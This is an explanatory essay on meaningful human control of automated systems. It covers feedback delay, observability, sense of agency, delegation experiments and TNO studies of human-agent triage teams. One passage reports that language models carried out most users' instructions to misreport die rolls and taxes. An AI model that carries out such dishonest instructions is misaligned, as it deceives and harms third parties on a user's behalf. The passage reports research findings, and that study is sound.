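A person whose nerves take 0.07 seconds to respond can balance a stick only if it is at least about half a metre long, while a machine with a camera and a delay of 0.02 seconds can balance one of 4 centimetres. In a hospital, information that arrives after a week may be good enough for conditions that develop over months, but it is useless for an infection that can kill in two days.

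No controller can fully make up for a delay. Schuster (2025), in *Multivariable Robust Control*, lists time delay among the features of a process that make perfect control impossible, because the controller would have to respond to events before they happened. *Performance Limitations in Control Systems with Sensor Time Delays* derives a related limit for delays in reporting, showing that as a sensor's delay grows, errors in the controller's model of the process necessarily reduce its performance more.

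These results concern controllers that follow fixed equations, whereas a hospital manager can ask questions or switch the software off. They also don't cover how waiting affects a person's attention and sense of responsibility. But the point about models also applies to people. Someone who gets information late has to rely more on what they already believe about the machine, so a false belief does more harm.

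### What the display leaves out

Feedback requires a measurement, and the measurement may omit what matters most. Engineers call a system observable if someone who knows its inputs can work out its full internal state by watching its outputs for a limited time. *Output Feedback Control*, a set of lecture notes from syscop, gives this definition for linear systems, along with a test that can be applied by hand to a simplified model of a hospital.

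The state of this hospital on any day consists of b, the number of occupied beds, and h, the number of patients getting worse at home because the software wrongly sent them there. The manager's display shows only b. The equations leave out ordinary admissions and discharges because the manager knows about them and can subtract them.

Suppose the patients at home never come back. Then nothing changes from one day to the next:

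b tomorrow = b today

h tomorrow = h today

The test uses a grid of numbers called the observability matrix. Here, its top row shows how much b and h each contribute to today's reading on the display, and its bottom row shows how much today's b and h contribute to tomorrow's reading. Both readings simply equal b, so the rows are

(1, 0)

(1, 0)

The bottom row repeats the top one, so the matrix has only one independent row (rank 1). Working out two unknown numbers takes two independent rows, so the system isn't observable. If the display shows 100 beds today, it will show 100 tomorrow, whether nobody is getting worse at home or 500 people are. Another year of readings would not reveal the harm.

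Now suppose that a share a of the patients at home is readmitted each day:

b tomorrow = b today + a × h today

h tomorrow = (1 − a) × h today

The rows become

(1, 0)

(1, a)

As long as a is greater than zero, the rows are independent, the matrix has rank 2, and the harm is only delayed. If a is 10% and the display goes from 100 to 102, the two extra patients are a tenth of those who were at home, so there were 20. For larger systems, engineers write C for what the display measures and A for how the state changes at each step. The rows are then C, CA, CA², up to CAⁿ⁻¹ for a state of n numbers, and the matrix must have rank n.

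A system can pass this test and the manager may still learn little from it in practice. If the display is wrong by one bed, the estimate of patients at home is wrong by 10 when a is 10%, and by 100 when a is 1%. The manager also has to know a, because two extra patients could be a tenth of 20 or a hundredth of 200. Somebody also has to do the calculation, since observability only means that the readings contain enough information. If the patients go to a different hospital, as the man with the infection did, the first hospital's display shows no more than if they had stayed at home.

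Feedback from an incomplete display can even make things worse. Each sick person who goes home frees a bed, so a manager who wants free beds and relies on the display will see occupancy fall and conclude that the discharge rule is working. They may then loosen the rule further. This would free more beds, but more people would get worse at home, where the display doesn't track them.

Hidden parts of a system can matter less if they settle down by themselves. The syscop notes call a system detectable when all its hidden parts do this, which is a weaker requirement than observability. If the patients at home recovered, their number would shrink towards zero, and the manager's ignorance would matter less each day. But their number would shrink just as reliably if they died. Adding a running total of deaths to the state would make the system undetectable again, because that total never shrinks.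 The mathematics doesn't determine which numbers belong in the state, so people have to choose them beforehand.

The same notes explain how Rudolf Kalman and his collaborators divided linear systems into four parts, according to whether inputs can steer each part and whether outputs reveal it. The part that people can steer but can't see is the worrying one for meaningful human control. The patients at home belong to this part. The hospital could affect what happens to them by visiting them or sending fewer sick people home, but nothing on the display would prompt anyone to do so.

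Testing can also miss hidden effects. Åström describes a controlled system that responds smoothly when its operator changes the target. But a small, steady push from outside makes the error grow without limit, because the controller cancels the instability only in the response to commands. Åström complains that papers and books often graph only that response. A developer who tested only whether a machine followed instructions could make the same mistake.

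### Counting the errors

A rough calculation shows how much more harm accumulates when errors are late or hidden. Suppose the hospital's software makes 60 decisions an hour and 2% of them are wrong, which is 1.2 errors an hour. Staff fix the fault as soon as one error comes to light. The average number of wrong decisions by then is

1/q + e × d

where q is the share of errors that ever come to light, e is the number of errors per hour, and d is the delay in hours before an error shows.

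If every error takes half an hour to show, the software makes about 1.6 wrong decisions by the time the first one shows, counting that one and an average of 0.6 more during the wait. If errors take 48 hours to show, it makes 2,880 more decisions during the wait, of which an average of 57.6 are wrong, for a total of about 59. If errors take 48 hours and only one in twenty ever shows, the software makes an average of 20 errors up to and including the first one that will show, which raises the total to about 78.

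This calculation assumes that the software runs day and night at a steady rate, that its errors are independent, that the ones that show are a random sample, and that staff can find and fix the cause after seeing one. The last assumption is optimistic. If staff needed to see three errors before they believed there was a problem, the total would be about 118 instead of 78. The assumption of a random sample is also doubtful, because the errors that never show may mostly involve people who live alone and have nobody to bring them back. Staff might then fix the errors they can see and leave the others.

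Delay does more harm when decisions are made faster. With the same error rate and the same 48-hour delay, a doctor who made six decisions an hour would make about 7 wrong decisions before the first came to light, compared with the software's 59. If a hospital replaces the doctor with equally accurate software, and errors still take two days to come to light, more patients will suffer before anyone notices a fault. When errors are hidden, the number of additional wrong decisions doesn't depend on speed in this way, but it has no upper limit. If only one error in a thousand showed, the software would make more than a thousand wrong decisions before one came to light, and if none showed, it would continue making them indefinitely.

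### Does delay remove control?

These problems don't prove that people lose control whenever effects are delayed. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of a guided torpedo. Few people would say that the torpedo makes a moral decision when it hits a ship. Humans made that decision when they launched it, and the torpedo carries it out.

*Autonomous control is human control* (2018) makes a similar argument about autonomous weapons in general. It appeared on a blog run by the International Committee of the Red Cross, which doesn't necessarily share its view. The post argues that because humans write the software, the weapon follows a process that humans specified, unless the software malfunctions. The choice is therefore always between a decision a human makes "live" and one a human specified earlier, never between a human's decision and a machine's. Van der Waa and colleagues likewise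 read Boardman and Butcher's definition as covering control that people exercise months ahead, while preparing a mission or designing a system.

The argument works best when the instruction leaves the machine little to interpret. Van Diggelen and colleagues contrast the torpedo with a naval mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain kind of ship, and with an unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat. The people who lay the mine don't know which ship will come, and those who launch the vessel leave it to classify threats. Van Diggelen and colleagues don't draw a sharp line between carrying out a decision and making one, and think experts must judge how much freedom a machine has to interpret its instructions.

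The experts might look for three conditions from control theory. The syscop notes state that someone can estimate a system's state without feedback if the system is stable, their model of it is accurate, and there are no significant disturbances. A torpedo on a short run comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, but a mine that lies on the seabed for a year does not, because a ceasefire may begin in the meantime. The delay matters here because it gives circumstances time to change from what people assumed when they gave the instruction.

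According to the ICRC post, the law requires attackers to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack if circumstances change. A decision made beforehand can fulfil this duty only if someone foresaw the kind of change and the machine can detect it. In the comments, a reader asked how programmers could control what a machine learns later. The author replied that developers would have to limit in advance what it could learn, but acknowledged that it was unclear whether a weapon would need a new legal review whenever it learned a significant new behaviour.

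A 2019 article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine says that fire-and-forget weapons, which need no guidance after launch, are beyond meaningful human control, "at least in real time". But it also says that operators who make life-and-death decisions under time pressure, with overwhelming amounts of information, are very far from meaningful human control. If so, shortening the delay between a decision and its effect won't necessarily improve control.

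Delay weakens control most seriously by limiting what people know, because tracing depends on someone knowing a system's possible effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who listed what a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous drone. These considerations include whether the drone could comply with the law in that particular place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and whether staff could switch it off immediately. Most of them require predictions, and people get better at predicting when they can compare their predictions with what happened.

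The torpedo's crew can manage without feedback only because others got it earlier. Engineers and sailors watched many torpedoes hit or miss, then corrected the design and the instructions. If nobody had ever observed where a type of torpedo went, a crew could still launch one, but they would hardly know what they were deciding to do. Control exercised in advance therefore depends on feedback from earlier uses.

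### One mission and many

Control within a mission is the power to change its outcome, while control across missions is the power to use what happened in one mission to do better in the next. A torpedo crew may have no control within the mission after launch, but their navy can have a great deal across missions. It is also possible to have control within each case but little across cases. A doctor may be able to overrule every decision by the hospital's software, but if nobody ever tells them what became of the patients, they won't find out whether they were right to overrule it, even after ten years.

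Some arrangements are designed to rely on control across missions. In one of the team designs that van der Waa and colleagues tested, the software acts alone on values that a person stated beforehand, while the person watches the results and adjusts the values for next time. Van Diggelen and colleagues write that people predict a machine's responses better as they become familiar with it, so control can grow as a team works together. Familiarity helps only if it brings accurate knowledge. A manager who has watched the bed display for years may be familiar with the software and still know nothing about the patients at home.

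The results also have to reach someone who can act on them. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, argues that human control over autonomous weapons is most effective when it is exercised across the entire targeting process. But many people share that process. An analysis cited by van Diggelen and colleagues lists 24 stages, from the political decision to go to war through to the attack itself. A soldier may see the damage from an attack while the planner whose faulty instruction caused it hears nothing. The effect is then hidden from the person who needs to know about it, even though someone else in the organisation has seen it.

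Control across missions has limits even when the right person learns the outcome. It can't help those already harmed by then, so whoever approves the hospital's software should ask whether it is acceptable to discover a fault only after 59 wrong decisions. It doesn't help with a decision that people make only once. It also requires later missions to resemble earlier ones. If developers update the software every two weeks and outcomes take six months to arrive, each outcome concerns a version about 13 updates old.

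## What do delay and distance do to the person in charge?

When the result of a decision is delayed or distant, the person in charge may stop feeling that they caused it, learn the wrong lesson from it, or ask a machine to do something they would be ashamed to do themselves. The mathematics of feedback leaves out these reactions because it treats the person as a device that receives a reading and makes a correction. Psychologists have studied all three reactions in experiments, but mostly with delays of seconds or minutes, and sometimes with no delay.

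### The feeling of having done it

The sense of agency is the feeling of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events. Psychologists can ask people how much control they felt, but people may answer with what they think must be true. *Intentional Binding and the Sense of Agency* (Moore and Obhi, 2012) traces a less direct measure to work that Patrick Haggard and colleagues published about ten years earlier. When people choose to press a key and a tone follows, the interval between the two seems shorter to them than when a machine pushes their finger down. Researchers call this effect intentional binding. People can estimate the interval without knowing that their estimates reveal anything about control.

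*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) used both measures in a simple flight simulator. Thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory, none of them expert at controlling aircraft, watched an aircraft follow its route. Whenever another aircraft got in the way, avoiding it took three steps: choosing a new heading, entering it with a scroll wheel and pressing a button to engage it. In the least automated condition, the participant did all three. In the next, software chose the heading. In the third, software also entered it, and the participant only pressed the button. In the last, software did everything.

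A message appeared 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds after the command took effect, showing whether the command had resolved the conflict. Participants estimated this interval after every trial. After the nine trials in each condition, they rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. With each step up in automation, the interval seemed longer and the ratings fell.

In three of the four conditions, participants pressed the same button at the end, so the difference between those conditions came from whether they had chosen and entered the heading themselves. Approving a machine's proposal apparently feels less like acting than carrying out one's own decision, even when the machine can't proceed without approval. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* describes losing this feeling of acting as one proposed reason operators struggle to retake control when automation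 fails.

The experiment had only thirteen participants, each of whom gave just three estimates for each combination of delay and automation. It also reveals less about delay than about automation, because participants rated their control once per condition, after a mixture of delays. The ratings therefore can't show whether they felt less in control when they had to wait longer. Berberian and colleagues left the question of whether people who feel more in control also perform better to future research.

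The two measures agreed closely in the simulator, but they sometimes disagree. When an action has an unexpected result, people may perceive the action and result as closer together in time and yet report less control. Several earlier studies found weaker binding at longer intervals, whereas in the simulator automation clearly affected the estimates at 1.5 and 2.25 seconds but not at 0.75. Berberian and colleagues suggest that binding depends on the delays people are used to in a particular task. They compare this with how rats learn to avoid a food most readily when illness follows after the normal digestion time rather than immediately.

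It is also uncertain what binding measures. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, a 2019 review, concludes from the simulator study that automation changes both how people perceive cause and effect and how much they attribute to themselves. A designer who wants to know whether operators feel in control should therefore also ask them, rather than rely only on their estimates of time.

### How much delay is too much?

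Experiments that vary delay directly mostly use delays of less than a second. In *The Sense of Agency Is More Sensitive to Manipulations of Outcome*, participants judged whether they had caused what they saw after lags of 100 to 600 milliseconds. They said "it was me" less often as the lag grew. The decline was steeper when the delay affected the outcome of a movement than when it affected the movement of a virtual hand.

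Nobody has found a single delay at which people stop feeling in control. *The relationship and difference between delay detection ability and judgment* reports that people can notice a lag of about 250 milliseconds, but that this may be too short to weaken their judgement that they are in control. *A multi-dimensional framework for prosthetic embodiment*, a review about artificial limbs, cites an experiment in which people had to attribute a delayed movement either to themselves or to an outside cause. They still chose themselves at delays of up to 1.1 seconds.

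Succeeding at a task can preserve a person's feeling of control even when the machine responds late or ignores some commands. In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015) asked people to steer a moving dot into a square with two keys, and varied how long the dot took to respond. In one condition, the computer ignored wrong commands. Participants did better with this help and felt more in control, although fewer of their commands took effect. Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2017) later found that such help also made people less likely to notice the delay.

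These participants wanted the dot in the square, and the computer helped by ignoring keypresses that worked against that goal, so they weren't simply deceived. In the terms of the tracking condition, it responded to a more distant reason over a nearer one. But luck can increase people's sense of control just as this help did. *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency* (Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe, 2018) used a target that changed colour unpredictably, and a trial counted as a success only if the dot arrived while the target was the right colour. Steering felt almost the same to participants in successful and failed trials, but they reported more control after the successes.

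People can feel more in control while performing worse. *Modified sensory feedback enhances the sense of agency during continuous body movements* describes a virtual reality experiment in which delay reduced people's ratings of control and increased their movement errors. When the researchers altered the display so that it no longer showed participants' actual movements, both the ratings and the errors went up.

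These results are discouraging for a hospital manager whose display omits the patients getting worse at home. The manager sees mostly successes, and success makes people feel in control. None of the experiments hid failures from participants for long periods, so applying their results to the hospital is an inference. Still, a manager's confidence that the software is under control should reassure others only if the manager would have heard about failures.

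### Fighting simulated fires

The feeling of control would matter less if people reliably learned from results, even when those results came late. Since the 1960s, researchers have studied this kind of learning with tasks in which each decision changes the situation for the next. The psychologist Berndt Brehmer used a simulated forest fire, in which the participant acts as fire chief, watches a map and sends out firefighting units. Because the fire spreads while the units travel, the chief has to send enough units for the size the fire will be when they arrive.

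In *Heuristics in dynamic decision making*, Brehmer and Elg (2005) distinguish three kinds of delay that roughly match the lags in the hospital example. Dead time corresponds to the action lag, time constants to the effect lag (which here includes the units' journey), and information delays to the reporting lag. A chief who sees only that results are late can't tell which kind of delay caused the lateness, although each calls for a different response.

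In Brehmer's early experiments, people coped with the journey times by sending many units quickly, but had considerable trouble with dead time and late reports. *Achieving what cannot be done* (Brehmer and Nählinder, 2004) suggests this may be because people can watch the units cross the map but have to infer the other delays.

Even when people could see the delay, they didn't learn to allow for it precisely. Brehmer and Nählinder gave ten students 28 fires to fight. Close fires needed one unit and distant fires needed four, but the students sent an average of 3.2 and 4.2. They had also moved nearly all their units before each fire began, apparently so they could treat every fire alike. In a second experiment, with 40 students, those who couldn't move their units beforehand didn't distinguish between the two kinds of fire.

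Brehmer and Elg gave 46 students 60 practice fires with rapid feedback. Each fire needed one or two units, and the students were shown the right solution after every mistake. They still didn't learn the delays. Instead, they followed a rule that Brehmer and Elg call "better safe than sorry" and sent more units than necessary.

Such rules can work well. Many American cities place fire stations so that a crew can reach any burning house within a set number of minutes, which leaves the fire chief with fewer difficult predictions to make. But extra units cost money, and the rule only helps if someone knows there is a fire.

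### Managing stock and running a firm

Delay alone doesn't always make people perform worse. Diehl (1989), in *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*, asked students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to adjust a factory's production over 30 rounds to keep its stock close to a target at the lowest cost. In most trials, production also affected sales, either immediately or after two or four rounds.

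Among the nine students who finished, the length of the delay made no measurable difference, but how strongly production affected sales did. On a scale where 1 means the lowest possible cost, students averaged 0.70 when production didn't affect sales, and between 0.44 and 0.56 when it affected them most. Nine people are too few to show that delay is harmless, and Diehl had told them how long each delay would be, which people at work often don't know. *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making* (Diehl and Sterman, 1995) is one of many later papers that reported that delay does harm performance.

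When effects are delayed, people often forget about actions that are already under way but haven't yet had an effect. They also tend to blame outside events for swings they caused themselves. Knowing about these difficulties may not be enough to overcome them. In *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making* (2002), participants' explanations of their decisions showed that they were aware of what made the task complex, but they couldn't cope with it under either of the two formats used to present results.

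Delay can also draw people towards a less profitable plan. *Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance* describes an experiment in which 249 online participants ran a simulated service firm. In each of four rounds, they chose how much to pay staff and how to organise the work over 24 simulated quarters. Investing in capable staff was 50% more profitable in the end, but profits fell before they rose. Cutting labour costs paid off sooner. Participants who faced longer delays ended up closer to the cost-cutting plan and earned less. The effect was modest. Delay, random variation in results and the participants' backgrounds together explained only about 3% to 7% of the differences in what people chose and earned.

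Rahmandad and Gary (2020), in *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies*, also tested experienced managers. Longer delays pushed them towards plans with quick returns, as they did other participants. The managers were more confident in their existing beliefs, so they did worse than participants without their experience when the simulated firm didn't work as the managers expected. By the same logic, a manager supervising discharge software may favour a setting that frees beds today over one that prevents readmissions next month, because the freed beds are visible sooner.

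### When experience misleads

Years of practice might teach people what a laboratory session can't. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgement goes wrong, while Gary Klein studied people who judge well under pressure, such as fire commanders. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they compared their views and found that they largely agreed. Trustworthy intuition requires surroundings regular enough to provide reliable cues, and long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Nurses in neonatal intensive care work in these conditions. They can sometimes recognise a dangerous infection before a blood test detects it, and they soon find out whether they were right.

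The same person can meet the conditions for one task but not for another. Kahneman and Klein observe that psychotherapists, intelligence analysts and finance professionals get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements, but the feedback on their long-term judgements is late, sparse and ambiguous. Success at the short-term judgements can make them overconfident about the long-term ones. A doctor who supervises discharge software may be very good at judging how ill a patient is today but much worse at predicting how the patient will be in a week. The doctor may feel equally certain of both judgements, because people can't tell from how an intuition feels whether it comes from skill.

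Even fast, regular feedback can be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who predicted which patients on the ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands, so he infected them. His predictions kept coming true, and he did more harm as he practised more. He saw every patient fall ill but didn't know that his examinations were the cause.

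Statistics do not always correct a false impression. Kahneman once interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. The training school's results showed that his unit's predictions were almost worthless, yet he still felt sure about each new candidate. Sending hospital doctors an annual error rate might have just as little effect on their confidence in individual cases.

Kahneman and Klein drew their conclusions from many other people's studies rather than a new experiment. Their conditions apply to intuition, not to every way of learning. Someone who writes down predictions and compares them with outcomes a year later can learn from slow feedback, and a statistical analysis can find weak patterns that no individual would notice. An organisation can learn this way even when its members' intuitions don't improve, as long as somebody collects the outcomes.

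### Asking a machine to cheat

A person may know exactly what a machine will do and still find it easier to let the machine do it. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this with die rolls. Each of 597 participants saw ten rolls and earned one cent for every point reported, so anyone who saw a 2 could gain four cents by reporting a 6. One group reported the rolls themselves. The others had to instruct a simple program to report for them.

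The researchers varied how participants gave instructions. Some wrote a rule for each number, such as "if the die shows 2, report 2". Others trained the program by choosing one of three sets of example reports, which were honest, somewhat inflated or always 6. The rest set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". In a second study, 801 participants could choose whether to delegate, and about half did. The results for those who delegated were nearly the same as in the first study.

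| How participants reported | What counted as honest | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| By themselves | Every report matched the roll | About 95% |
| Through rules | Every rule matched the roll | About 75% |
| Through training examples | The honest set, out of three | About 50% |
| Through a goal | "Maximize accuracy", out of seven positions | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to how explicitly people had to ask for dishonesty. Someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" can't avoid seeing that this is a lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can get a false report without spelling it out. Honesty also fell when people wrote explicit rules, which the researchers hadn't expected, so even plain instructions seem to create some distance from the lie.

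The experiment shows that a vague instruction can produce far more false reports than a precise one, whatever people had in mind, but it doesn't prove that 85% of people wanted to cheat. A person who set the dial at random would land on the honest position one time in seven, or about 14% of the time, which is close to the 15% observed. Some participants may also have considered a middle setting a sensible compromise without thinking of it as cheating. The findings held when the researchers changed the labels on the dial and when they analysed the numbers reported, but a middle setting would inflate those numbers too.

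Vagueness is a poor excuse under the tracing condition. In a separate check, most people correctly predicted what a program trained on each set of examples would do, so those who chose the dishonest examples were in a position to understand the effect, and others could fairly blame them for it.

### Is it the machine or the delegation?

In another study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and a machine. The participants described about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans. They found a small difference when they replaced the die with a tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, people intended a machine to declare 82.9% of their earnings and a human agent to declare 85.0%.

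Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. The four language models in the study carried out about 95% of them in the die task and 60% in the tax task. Those models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and the rates may not hold for current ones. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions reduced cheating the most. A subordinate who refuses gives the person in charge a reason to reconsider, which an obedient machine does not.

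Giving orders may also weaken the sense of agency. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2022 review, describes an experiment in which people felt less agency when they ordered others to act than when they acted themselves. Those who obeyed the orders also felt less agency than when they chose freely. Both people may therefore feel less than fully responsible for a result they helped to cause.

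Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reports that people acted more prosocially when they delegated to artificial agents in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. But it also cites a survey of more than 90 experiments in which people tended to be more selfish when computer players were present.

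*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025) reports that when participants couldn't tell whether they were dealing with a person or a language model, they delegated about 41% of their decisions, yet payoffs didn't fall. Participants were also about as generous towards a model that someone had chosen to use as towards one that had taken over at random. This second result doesn't contradict what Köbis and colleagues found about people who delegate, because it concerns how people respond to delegation.

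### From seconds to months

The experiments on intentional binding support few conclusions about delays at work. They measure how long a second or two seems to last, and there is no reason to think the same process operates over three months. The findings about choice and success are more likely to apply to long delays, because people can still remember months later whether they made a decision and whether it turned out well.

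Experiments on learning can represent long delays because the number of decisions people make while they wait matters more than how long they wait. In the simulated firm, 24 quarters stood for six years, and a delay of four quarters meant that participants made four more sets of choices before they saw the full result. Measured in decisions, laboratory delays are often shorter than those in real automated systems, since software like the hospital's makes thousands of decisions in two days.

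Laboratory tasks also leave out much that makes real delays difficult. Participants remember what they did a few minutes ago, nobody replaces them halfway through, and the rules of the simulation stay the same. At work, the manager who approved a setting may have left by the time its effects appear, and the software may have changed. But real managers can also consult records, ask colleagues and investigate a surprising case. The experiments could therefore understate or overstate the harm that delay does at work.

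The die-roll experiments isolate the effect of how openly people have to state what they want. They didn't vary delay, and participants could earn no more than 60 cents from ten rolls. It would be risky to infer from these results whether people would ask for worse things if the victims suffered a year later.

A hospital could send outcome reports sooner to a randomly chosen half of its supervisors. It could then compare how much control each group says it has with how many faulty rules that group finds and corrects.

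## What happens to control when the machine takes more of the decisions?

People don't necessarily lose control as fast as a machine takes over decisions, because they may still be able to correct or cancel what it does. A doctor who can cancel any of a machine's choices has more control than one who gave it instructions in the morning and can now only watch. Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, compared such arrangements in two experiments set in an overcrowded hospital during a pandemic.

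### Ways to share the decisions

A team design pattern is a reusable description of who decides, who watches and who may overrule in a human-agent team, where people and software or robotic agents share a task and its decisions. It leaves out job-specific details, so designers can use the same pattern in a hospital and on a warship.

Van der Waa and colleagues draw their patterns as pictures in which round figures (humans) and rectangular figures (agents) lift blocks (tasks). Red blocks are tasks that involve moral decisions. Every human has a heart, because people have their own moral values. An agent has a full heart if its model of those values is good enough to make moral decisions, half a heart if it can only recognise such decisions, and no heart if it has no such model.

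Recognising a moral decision takes a simpler model than making one. Suppose two patients need intensive care and only one bed is free. An agent with only the simpler model could recognise that somebody has to choose between the patients and pass the decision to a doctor, without knowing how to choose.

Van der Waa and colleagues built three patterns into a simulated emergency unit. Patients arrived quickly, and participants had to send each one to intensive care, an ordinary ward, or home. There were too few beds, and patients got worse while they waited.

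- In the advising design, the human makes every decision. The agent shows the patient's chances of survival under each option and recommends one.
- In the divided design, the agent proposes which patients it will handle and which it will leave to the human. The human may reallocate any of them.
- In the autonomous design, the agent decides every case alone, using values that the human stated beforehand. The human watches but can't intervene, and may adjust the values before the next round.

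The autonomous design is meant for work that people can't take part in because it is too fast for them, as in missile defence, or because they lose contact with the machine, as in underground rescue. Hospital admissions rarely meet either condition. Van der Waa and colleagues chose the admissions task because it forces people to make moral decisions under pressure, and because health professionals could judge whether the simulation was realistic. The participants rated its realism at about 76 out of 100.

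### Four answers and a hospital bed

Value elicitation means asking a person for their moral priorities beforehand so that an agent can act on them. Van der Waa and colleagues used a questionnaire about four patient characteristics: age (over or under 60), profession (medical or not), gender, and whether the patient had children. For each one, participants could favour either group or neither.

The agent scored a patient's symptoms as 1 (mild), 2 (average) or 3 (severe). Then, for each characteristic on which the participant had stated a priority, it added 0.25 if the patient belonged to the favoured group and subtracted 0.25 if not. Patients who scored at least 2.5 went to intensive care, others who scored at least 1.5 went to the ward, and the rest went home.

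Suppose a participant favours people under 60, medical workers, women and parents. A 45-year-old nurse with two children has average symptoms, so her score is

2 + (4 × 0.25) = 3

and the agent sends her to intensive care. A 70-year-old former builder without children has severe symptoms, so his score is

3 − (4 × 0.25) = 2

and the agent sends him to the ward. The sicker patient gets less care, and by this formula he would get less care even if every intensive care bed were free.

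The participant might be horrified by this result. Participants could choose on the questionnaire which groups to favour but not how strongly, and the designers decided that each answer would count for 0.25. Someone who wanted age to matter only as a tie-breaker between equally ill patients could not say so. The agent would therefore act on a mixture of the participant's reasons and the designers', and a participant who had never seen a worked example could hardly predict the outcome.

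The answers didn't cover some situations. When two patients had the same score and only one bed was free, the agent in the divided design passed both to the human. The autonomous agent gave the bed to whichever patient came first, which is also a moral choice, and one that no participant had made.

### What seven health professionals felt

Seven health professionals tried the simulation in November 2020. Four had done triage (deciding who gets which care) as volunteers, for example with the Red Cross, and three worked in hospitals. Each assessed 16 patients alone and then worked through another 16 under each design, always in the order advising, divided, autonomous. A technical problem kept one participant from trying the divided design. They thought aloud as they worked, and an interviewer asked them about the experience afterwards.

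The professionals felt most in control in the advising design, where they made every decision themselves, and five of the seven ranked it first. All seven felt strongly responsible for the patients. But they may have had less control than they thought. Many said they took the agent's disagreement as a sign to change their minds. They assumed that its advice reflected what doctors in general would do, and one remarked that "all those other doctors probably know best". They did not know that the advice came from ten people with no expertise, whom the researchers had asked to assign care as if beds were unlimited.

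The divided design gave participants some feeling of control, and everyone who tried it liked being able to overrule the agent's allocation, but five found it hard to keep track of what was happening. If the agent filled the last intensive care bed, that changed what they could do for their own patients, so they felt they had to watch the agent's patients too. The other participants trusted the agent and felt they had more time. One deliberately left patients with the agent so that those patients would get care sooner. On a five-point scale, participants rated their feeling of responsibility at 4.16 on average, compared with 4.58 in the advising design, but there were too few participants for this difference to mean much.

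All seven were uncomfortable with the autonomous design. Several recognised that the agent was following the values they had stated, but none felt that stating those values had given them control over it. They also felt less responsible for the patients than they did with the other designs. One said they didn't feel part of a team because they played no role in the decisions. Six liked this design least, and the seventh would accept it only if the human could overrule the agent.

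Four of the professionals also said they weren't motivated to supervise the autonomous agent, because it worked so fast that they lost track. This is a serious problem for the design, in which the human only watches the agent and improves its instructions. Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that people who don't feel responsible for an agent's behaviour won't be motivated to control it. If so, people who feel less in control can end up having less control.

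A study of seven people can show what might go wrong, but not how often. The fixed order of the rounds is also a weakness, because participants had already been through three rounds and 48 patients when the autonomous round began, and most had just got used to being able to overrule the agent. Some of their discomfort may have come from tiredness or from having just lost that ability.

### Measuring control in three ways

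Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment with the same three designs, mainly to find practical ways of measuring meaningful human control.

The data date from February 2021, when Dutch hospitals feared they would soon have to ration intensive care. The 21 participants had no medical background. Each first worked alone and then tried the three designs in random order, which removes the problem of the fixed sequence.

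Van den Bosch and colleagues divide meaningful human control into three parts. Subjective control means felt control. Normative control is the power to make the team follow rules, such as medical guidelines, that an outside authority has set. Moral control is the power to make the team act on the participant's personal values. The table shows how they measured each part and what they found.

| Part | Measure | Result |
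|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Agreement with four statements about the task | No significant difference between conditions |
| Subjective | Contentment with the decisions about four random patients | No significant difference |
| Normative | Share of decisions that one expert considered compliant with the guidelines | Highest in the divided design, then the advising design |
| Moral | Match between decisions and the participant's stated priorities | Close to zero in every condition |

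The clearest result is that teams complied with the guidelines most often when human and agent divided the patients. Compliance was lowest when participants worked alone, and it was not significantly higher with the autonomous agent. About 54% of all decisions complied, a low figure that partly reflects the shortage of beds. More simulated patients also survived in the advising and divided designs, although the researchers claim no medical validity for the model that determined who lived.

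Compliance is only indirect evidence of control because, as Van den Bosch and colleagues acknowledge, a team may follow the rules by coincidence. Their expert, an ambulance nurse with more than 20 years' experience, also judged each patient separately, without knowing how many beds were free. If a participant sent a severely ill but otherwise fit patient to the ward to save the last intensive care bed for someone sicker, that might count as a violation under the expert's list, even if it let the team do more good overall. The researchers think participants did plan ahead like this, but they can't confirm it from their data.

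The autonomous agent's poor result may also be due less to autonomy than to its formula, which differed from the 2021 version. The new formula added physical fitness to the social characteristics, combined all five into a priority between −1 and +1, and added this to the symptom score. Intensive care now required a total of at least 3. A severely ill patient started at exactly 3, so any net disadvantage put them on the ward. For example, if a participant has no social preferences, the default rule subtracts 0.1 for age from the score of a severely ill 65-year-old of average fitness who doesn't work in healthcare, and the patient misses intensive care with a score of 2.9.

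Van den Bosch and colleagues attribute the lower compliance to the human's lack of influence. But a lower threshold might have produced a different ranking even if the human had just as little influence. The experiment therefore shows that people improved on this particular agent, but doesn't establish whether they would improve on a better one.

### Why the moral measure found nothing

To measure moral control, the researchers checked each decision against the participant's stated priorities. If a participant favoured married patients, sending a married patient to intensive care scored +1, to the ward 0, and home −1. The averages ranged from −0.22 to 0.12, and neither the overall average nor the differences between conditions were statistically significant.

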